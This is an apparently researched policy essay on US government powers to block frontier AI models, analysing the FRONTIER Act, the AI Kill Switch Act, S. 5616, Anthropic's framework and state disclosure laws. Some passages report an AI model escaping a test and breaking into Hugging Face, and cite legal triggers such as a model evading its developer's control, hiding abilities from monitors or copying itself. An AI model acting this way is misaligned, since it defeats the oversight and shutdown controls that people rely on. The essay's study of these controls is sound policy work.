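Suppose government review costs a developer $10 million in testing, staff and legal fees. That is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. The larger company might welcome required review because it would hurt smaller rivals much more. That company would probably also know the officials and have helped design the tests.

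Critics can make this charge against Amodei. Axios expected his essay to revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to "lock in its own dominance" or uses frightening scenarios as marketing. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought AI companies designed their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves, while 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public.

Anthropic would probably benefit in some ways. It already does much of the testing and security work that its proposal would require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a large rival that had spent little on safety. Its reputation for caution would also be worth more if lawmakers treated its fears as justified.

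However, the proposal would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt, while Anthropic would face penalties based on its worldwide revenue. This largely answers the complaint about small companies, but it doesn't help a challenger that is about to cross the threshold. The proposal also exempts any small developer that builds a dangerous model.

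Amodei's motives don't determine whether the proposal is good. Carmakers with safe cars profit from crash ratings, and the ratings still help buyers. The informal American system, with its secret framework, also favours big companies.

### Ground lost to foreign rivals

An American agency can hold back an American model, but it can't stop a Chinese developer from launching one in Brazil. If American developers were six months ahead, a one-month review would leave them most of their lead, but a seven-month review would let a foreign rival reach customers first. President Trump has opposed slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

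The public gives this argument less weight. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% would keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development, so at least 59% hold both views.

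As with China's filing system, a review would probably delay sales more than research, because Alder's engineers could use Wren to help build the next model while they waited for approval. But because sales pay for research, long or repeated delays would eventually slow research too.

A sudden block can also do damage by encouraging other countries to build their own AI. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the June shutdown gave them another reason to do so. It counts some 46 governments funding about 135 such projects, and quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, calling the shutdown "another wake-up call". Distrust of American technology was already driving this, so the shutdown can't explain most of the projects. Still, a foreign hospital could plan around a two-month launch delay much more easily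 than around the sudden loss of a service it was using.

### Control over information

People use AI models to look things up and form opinions, so an agency that decides which models they can use has some control over what they learn. It could approve cautious models and delay a more outspoken one, without censoring any particular answer. In the United States, free-speech law might limit this, but only after someone sued.

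A developer can also keep using a model that the government has blocked, and perhaps the government can use it too. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, officials apparently asked because they feared that the model's hacking abilities would reach the wrong people and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the government and more customers. If so, officials were influencing who else could use a model that they wanted for themselves.

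Without a power to block, though, a few executives decide whether to release a model. Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy such capabilities. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But some Americans also doubt the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats, the party out of power, now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

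Under a government veto, executives could still withhold a model or change its answers, so users would need permission from both the company and the government. That restriction is reasonable if it keeps a weapons-capable model from criminals, but users would lose a great deal if officials could refuse a model for its politics. A law could confine the agency to a list of specific dangers, as long as Congress didn't keep adding to it.

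### Voluntary review as a first step

Some people resist even voluntary testing because they expect it to become compulsory. Once an office receives every important model before launch, officials can delay a release just by asking the developer to wait until testing is finished. Events in 2026 support this worry. The White House asked Anthropic to limit Mythos even though, as Transformer points out, it had no specific authority to block a model. OpenAI accepted a restricted launch of its own soon afterwards.

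Britain is a counterexample to the prediction that voluntary review will lead to compulsory approval, because AISI has tested frontier models since 2023 and still can't stop a release. American officials gained their influence without a blocking law, so their experience doesn't show that refusing to pass one would keep review voluntary. The prediction also worries only people who already think compulsory approval would be worse. The 65% of voters who told the AI Policy Institute they preferred required review might welcome it.

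### Objections to any veto and objections to a bad one

If an opponent of a power to block would accept one held by an independent agency, with published standards, a short deadline and a fast appeal to a court, their objection is to bad design. Deadlines would make it harder to punish a critic by delaying a release, written reasons would help a judge spot favouritism, and size thresholds would spare most start-ups.

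Other objections would remain. An agency that can stop a dangerous launch in time has to act before a court has heard all the evidence, so it will wrongly delay some developers by weeks or months. American safeguards don't bind companies in China. A faster appeal won't reassure people who think the tests are too unreliable to justify blocking any release, or people who believe adults should choose their own tools and the law should punish only those who use them to do harm.

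In 2025 Altman testified against pre-release approval in general, but his conditions in 2026 were about how the government should run its tests, so it isn't clear whether he would now accept a well-designed veto. Sacks opposed a review process for the whole industry and then defended an order against one company, so he seems to object more to a standing rule than to the government stopping a model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress has nearly the opposite concern. He objects more to restricting dangerous models case by case and in secret than to restricting them at all.

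## How a blocking power can be limited by law

On 23 July 2026, three weeks after Fable 5 came back online, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government shut down a frontier model. The more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), mostly concerns published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. But section 8 would let the commerce secretary stop a company from developing a frontier model, deploying it or using it internally.

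Neither bill has become law, but their details are still worth studying because one weak limit can undo a strong one. A strict test for issuing an order offers little protection if no judge can check whether officials met it, and officials can extend a 45-day block indefinitely if they can keep issuing new orders.

### The finding the secretary must make

The secretary could act only on finding that a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

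- give help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or a user.

Nothing here would let a secretary block a model for its political answers. But the word "imminent" limits the secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which requires the risk to be near but not the disaster itself. Suppose Wren, Alder's model from the earlier examples, has a small but material chance of helping someone start a pandemic within five years. A secretary could call that risk "present" as soon as Alder launched the model, because the chance would already exist. A judge might read "imminent" more strictly,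 but the definition gives the government a good argument.

Section 8 also doesn't require the secretary to consider what people would lose without the model (B in the blocking rule). This omission hardly matters in a real emergency, but if "present" covers remote dangers, the secretary could block a very useful model over a small chance of harm.

Anthropic's defence in June was that rival models could do the same thing, and the bill is unclear about how it would treat such a case. A developer could argue that help from a rival's public model is "publicly available". The government could respond that a separate exclusion for public information applies only if people can get the information from "a source other than a foundation model".

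The power covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to match the most dangerous abilities of today's models with an eighth of the computing power, a small laboratory could build a model with those abilities without being covered by the law.

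The secretary must consult the under secretary, but appoints the under secretary and doesn't need their agreement. If the department has published testing methods that bear on the danger, it must apply them before making the finding and attach the results to it. If the department has published no methods, it doesn't have to do this assessment, which gives it a reason not to publish any. Congress could remove that incentive by setting a deadline for publishing the methods.

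Warnings can also come from private auditors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor licensed by the department. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, an auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then decide not to act.

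### An order against Wren

The secretary would normally start with a provisional order, which needs only a "preliminary determination" and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons, and lasts 90 days. The secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force.

Suppose the department serves Alder with a provisional order on 1 September.

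| Date | What happens | Limit in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Alder receives the order and switches Wren off | The order takes effect at once |
| 3 September | Alder applies for a hearing | Alder has until 11 September |
| 4 September | Four committees of Congress have a copy of the order | Three days after the order |
| 3 October | The secretary rules against Alder after the hearing | 30 days after the application |
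| 8 October | The secretary issues a final order and publishes it | The provisional order lapses on 10 October |
| 9 October | Alder sues in the federal district court in Washington | Wren stays off unless the judge decides otherwise |
| 19 October | The court has set a schedule | Ten days after Alder sues |
| 6 January | The final order lapses | 90 days, unless the secretary renews it |

Wren would be offline for 127 days. If it earned Alder $5 million a day, Alder would lose $635 million. Section 8 provides no compensation if the order turns out to be a mistake.

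Before serving a provisional order, the secretary must normally notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. The secretary can skip these steps if the danger is too imminent, but must explain why in writing. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes' notice that Anthropic says it got in June might be enough.

In other ways Alder would be much better off than Anthropic was. The order must describe the source of the danger, any repair that would remove it and the conditions for lifting the order. The secretary must lift the order once Alder meets those conditions, and has 14 days to answer a request to lift it. If Alder repaired Wren and applied on 5 September, it would have an answer by 19 September, two weeks before the ruling on its hearing. This is probably the section's most valuable protection for a developer that can fix the problem.

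The secretary could also restrict particular users or uses instead of the whole model. For instance, an order could cut off anonymous accounts but let the water company keep using Wren to find its own weaknesses. The Commerce Department's June letter, by contrast, could restrict users only by nationality.

An order would cover modified versions of Wren and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only Alder, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so it wouldn't apply to strangers who had downloaded published weights.

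At the hearing, the secretary must show Alder all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for suspending a contractor, and there it sets a low standard, enough information for a reasonable belief. The hearing officer also works for the secretary, whereas the safeguards from *Freedman*, the film censorship case, require the government to justify itself promptly to a judge.

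The department must publish final orders, with redactions, but need not publish provisional ones. Customers could therefore lose access to Wren for weeks before they saw an official explanation.

### When a judge can step in

No court could review the evidence for a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. In the timeline, that takes 37 days, but Fable 5 was offline for only 19. If the secretary had used section 8 and lifted the order just as quickly, the shutdown would have ended before the hearing decision was due, and no judge would have examined the evidence. Congress would be the main outside check on a short shutdown.

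Courts could still hear a claim that section 8 itself, or the secretary's authority under the bill, is unconstitutional. This exception doesn't clearly cover a claim that a particular order punished a company for its speech, the kind of claim Anthropic won against the Pentagon in California. A judge might hear such a claim anyway, because courts usually expect Congress to be explicit before they give up the power to hear constitutional claims. But Alder could spend much of the 37 days arguing about whether the judge could hear the claim.

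Alder might get to court sooner by giving up its hearing. If it didn't apply for one, the secretary could issue a final order on 12 September and Alder could sue that day. But the secretary could wait until mid-October, so Alder would be taking a risk.

Once the order is final, the judge can overturn it if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, the judge checks whether the secretary considered the evidence and gave reasons that follow from it, but doesn't decide independently whether Wren is dangerous. This limited review makes sense for technical questions that judges can't easily answer, but the judge would probably uphold a mistaken order if it was careful and well explained.

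Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, twice what Wren earns in this example. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Closing off the older powers

A new power to block models does little for developers if officials can still use their old powers. Section 8 would therefore be the only authority under which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to have it declared so.

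The weakness is the phrase "because of". The June letter to Anthropic cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future secretary could send the same letter and argue that section 8 did not apply. Anthropic's lawyers would reply that the bill covers any action based "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, and they could quote David Sacks's remark about a cyber weapon.

A more serious problem is that the restriction on using other laws wouldn't apply to smaller dangers. A model expected to cause $200 million of damage would fall far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe, so the secretary would have more freedom to use export controls against it than against a catastrophic model. Congress could extend this rule to every restriction based on what a model can do, but it would have to make an exception for ordinary export controls on things like weights.

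The bill might even cover a request like the one OpenAI received, since it applies to any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. But making such a request unenforceable would change little if nobody has tried to enforce it.

### Three other designs

The other bill from 23 July is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9917, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a set of options in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* and suggested that lawmakers could combine them. An older bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department.

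| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's options | S. 5616 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | An agency, or a court at its request | An under secretary of commerce |
| Models | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million of computing, from firms earning at least $500 million from the technology | Over 10^25 operations, from large developers | Over 10^26 operations, available to US users |
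| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | A listed incident has happened | One of four violations | Too little protection against weapons or cyber risks |
| Length of an order | 45 days, then renewable 90-day periods | No limit | Until corrected, for bans on further models | No limit |
| Review | Hearing, then a court once the order is final | Reconsideration within five days; court petition within 60 days of the order | Court approval first, or fast review afterwards | New review or appeal to the secretary, 90 days each |
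| Maximum fine | $10 million a day | $20 million a day | Rises with worldwide revenue | $1 million a day |
| Prison | Up to 10 years | None | None | Up to 10 years |

The $20 million fine in the Kill Switch Act is for breaking the rules on emergency orders. Other violations, such as failing to keep a working shutdown system, would cost up to $2 million a day.

A developer would reach a judge fastest under the Kill Switch Act. Alder could petition the federal appeals court in Washington on the day of the order, without waiting for a final order. It could also ask the Department of Homeland Security to reconsider, but it would have only 48 hours to ask, and the request would count as denied if officials didn't answer within five days. The bill sets no end date for an order and doesn't require officials to explain how to get it lifted. A better law might combine the bill's early access to a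 court with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines.

The Kill Switch Act's power to order a shutdown is narrower than its sponsors suggest. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to two events: the OpenAI model that escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, and the government's use of export law against Anthropic. But officials could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident", which excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its agents were being tested when they broke in. The government could reply that a test ends once the model attacks a real company, since the bill describes red-teaming as work in "a controlled environment". A jailbreak like the one Amazon reported might not count either, because the listed incidents are mostly things a model does against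 the wishes of the people running it.

For models already in public use, though, the same trigger could be very broad. A model that accidentally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage would meet it. So would one that hides an ability from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, even if nobody is hurt. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate, so officials might have to slow a model down or suspend some accounts before shutting it off.

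S. 5616 is the closest of the four to prior approval. A developer would test its own model with a government-designed evaluation, then notify the new office. The office could open a review, finish it within 90 days and prohibit the launch. But the bill bars only the deployment of models the office has already prohibited, and doesn't plainly require a developer to wait for the review to end. The Commerce Department could have settled that by regulation. The 90 days would start only when officials accepted the notice, so they could gain time by calling it incomplete.

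Under S. 5616, the office would have measured a model's danger against what a person could do without any frontier model. This fixed baseline is worth copying because it would keep small increases in risk from adding up unnoticed.

Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if the developer hasn't published the required reports, if its outside evaluator isn't independent or qualified, if the evaluator lacked time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Under the strictest option, the agency would have to sue to do any of this. In an emergency it might act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

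The framework would also require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standard. If that rule had applied in June, the government would have had to show, with evidence a judge could examine, that Fable 5 was more capable than the rivals it left alone. Anthropic, as the company the government singled out, has an obvious interest in such a rule.

A law can also block releases without requiring officials to judge how dangerous a model is. S. 2938, a Senate bill from 2025, would bar developers from deploying models unless they had met their duties under an Energy Department testing programme, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. Officials would have less room to favour one company over another, because they would only check whether each had done what the law required. But a developer could meet every requirement and still release a dangerous model.

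### Disclosure laws in the states

Three states have passed laws on frontier models, and none of those laws gives officials a general power to approve releases. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

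New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it, and the amendments removed the ban.

Under that ban, the developer would have decided whether the risk was reasonable, and the state attorney general could have sued if she disagreed. Unlike with a licence, no agency would have tested or approved the model. This approach avoids delay and gives officials little power to abuse, but a developer can't know in advance what a court will consider unreasonable. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours is much easier to follow and enforce. But by dropping the ban, New York lost a legal reason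 to stop a launch that a developer has honestly described as dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this. One clause would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, and the sponsors' summary names all three laws as targets. The clause would also bar states from requiring certification or "other approval" before a release, so no state could set up its own licensing system for these risks. States could still regulate how people use AI and protect minors. In its framework, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the toughest measures the company proposes.

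### Secret evidence

Some of the best evidence against a model will be classified. If the National Security Agency finds that Wren can break into a particular kind of military network, the government won't want to explain how it knows.

Section 8 allows a classified annex for Congress and redactions in published orders, but makes no similar exception for the hearing. The secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order, which, read literally, means either showing secret information to Alder's staff or not relying on it. Officials would surely ask Congress to change this, and the change could easily go too far. If the secretary could withhold anything marked secret, Alder might have to spend its hearing guessing what it was accused of, as Anthropic had to in June.

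Courts can decide cases involving classified information quickly. The Pentagon Papers case went through three levels of courts in about two weeks, although the documents were classified. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing TikTok's sale seven days after hearing arguments, without considering classified evidence that the government had withheld from the company. Courts have also let lawyers with security clearances read classified files that their clients weren't allowed to see, as in the Guantánamo detention cases.

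The TikTok and Pentagon Papers cases suggest that courts can rule quickly, but both depended mainly on legal principles, while the case about Wren would depend on a test. A judge would need to know how often safe models fail that test, how much computing power the testers used and whether rival models got the same result. The judge couldn't find the error rates in a secret file if nobody had measured them. Congress could let the court appoint an expert with a security clearance to repeat the test, though the court would have to find one who doesn't depend on the companies or the government for their next job.

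### Dangers the law didn't list

If a law lists the only dangers that can justify blocking a model, officials can't add new subjects, such as the political questions in China's approval test. But they also can't block a model over a danger that lawmakers didn't think of.

Section 8 has some gaps. The damage must come from a single incident, so a model that helped criminals carry out 400 separate attacks costing $5 million each would do $2 billion of harm without qualifying. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, so a model that set off a stock-market crash might not qualify either. S. 5616 covered only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It left out the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, one of the main worries by the summer of 2026, although the cyber category would have covered some of the break-ins.

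Anthropic's version also limits whose evidence counts, because the agency can't act on "its own assessment of risk". Suppose government testers found that Wren gave real help with a pathogen, but the evaluator Alder hired missed it. The agency couldn't restrict Wren based on its own test. It would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified or hadn't had enough time or access. Anthropic does suggest that agencies could rate evaluators and assign them at random, which would make a careless or friendly one less likely. Still, a government that has found a serious danger should be able to show a court its own results.

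The case for limiting which dangers the agency can consider is stronger than the case for limiting its sources of evidence. Congress could list the dangers and let the agency use any reliable evidence about them. If a new kind of danger appeared, the agency could add it for, say, six months, after which it would drop off the list unless Congress voted to keep it. Officials could still abuse this temporary power, but they would have to name the new danger publicly before using it against a company.

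### Temporary orders that keep returning

The FRONTIER Act has a good rule against repeating provisional orders. The secretary can't issue a second one for the same activity unless the facts are materially different. No such rule applies to final orders, which the secretary can renew for 90 days at a time, as often as necessary, by making a new finding based on current facts.

Three renewals would keep Wren offline for 397 days in total. By then Alder's rivals might have replaced their own models several times, and Wren would have little value left when Alder could bring it back.

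A short emergency order can last much longer than its first expiry date if the government can renew it, as a recent American case from energy regulation shows. In May 2025 the Energy Department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which was about to close, to keep running for 90 days. It renewed the order in August and again in November. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that the Trump administration's orders overriding planned plant closures differ from historical practice and rest on "shaky legal ground".

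Supporters of section 8 can reply that the secretary must publish each renewal with its reasons, send it to Congress and defend it in court if the developer sues. That is more than many emergency laws require. And if a model remains dangerous, it would make no sense for the order to end automatically.

The court may not rule in time, however. Under the bill, judges must hurry, but they have no deadline for a ruling. Courts ruled on the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic about six and seven months after it made them. At that speed, the first final order against Alder would lapse before the judge decided whether it was lawful, and the secretary could replace it with a renewal based on a new finding. Courts sometimes decide a case after the order has lapsed if the same dispute is likely to recur, but by the time of a spring ruling, the order would already have kept Alder from releasing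 its model in the autumn.

A simple improvement would be to let the secretary renew an order once without a judge's approval, but require it for any later renewal. By then the government would have had more than seven months to collect evidence, so it should be able to meet a higher standard than a reasonable belief. This change would probably end orders that officials had renewed out of habit or spite, while still keeping dangerous models offline.

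### The shutdown system as a target

The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a working way to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. An attacker who gained control of this safety measure could use it to cause an enormous outage, which would disrupt any hospitals and banks that relied on the model.

This fear has some precedent in the US, where a system built for lawful access to phone networks helped to create a valuable target for hackers. American phone companies must build their networks so that police can carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In 2024 US authorities revealed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several phone companies and copied information collected for that kind of surveillance.

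Developers can already turn off hosted models, as Anthropic did within hours of receiving the June order. Under the bill, officials would order the developer to use its own controls, so there would be no government switch for hackers to steal. An outage is also easier to notice than a secret wiretap, and the developer can usually restore the service. The added security risk is probably small for a company that already has good security, and larger for one that hastily builds an emergency system to satisfy a regulator.

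The Homeland Security Department could reduce the danger through its detailed rules, by requiring two people to approve a shutdown, keeping the controls off the public internet and making developers practise using them. The bill already requires the department to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and to consider gentler measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. Losing only the newest model would disrupt a hospital much less than losing access to all of them.

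Supporters of the bill argue that reliable controls would help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said in the announcement from Lieu's office, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." This argument may hold for businesses that hesitate to trust AI agents with important work. It's less persuasive for published weights, which the developer no longer controls. The system also wouldn't help if a model had copied itself to someone else's computers, unless the developer could find those computers and get their owners to act.

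### Where the bills stand

As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and no action since the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that one of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, hoped to add rules on containing models during tests.

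The House was moving slowly on AI in general. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September. The official record of the Kill Switch Act shows only its introduction. S. 5616 lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, about two weeks after the bill was introduced. The two House bills will also lapse on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.
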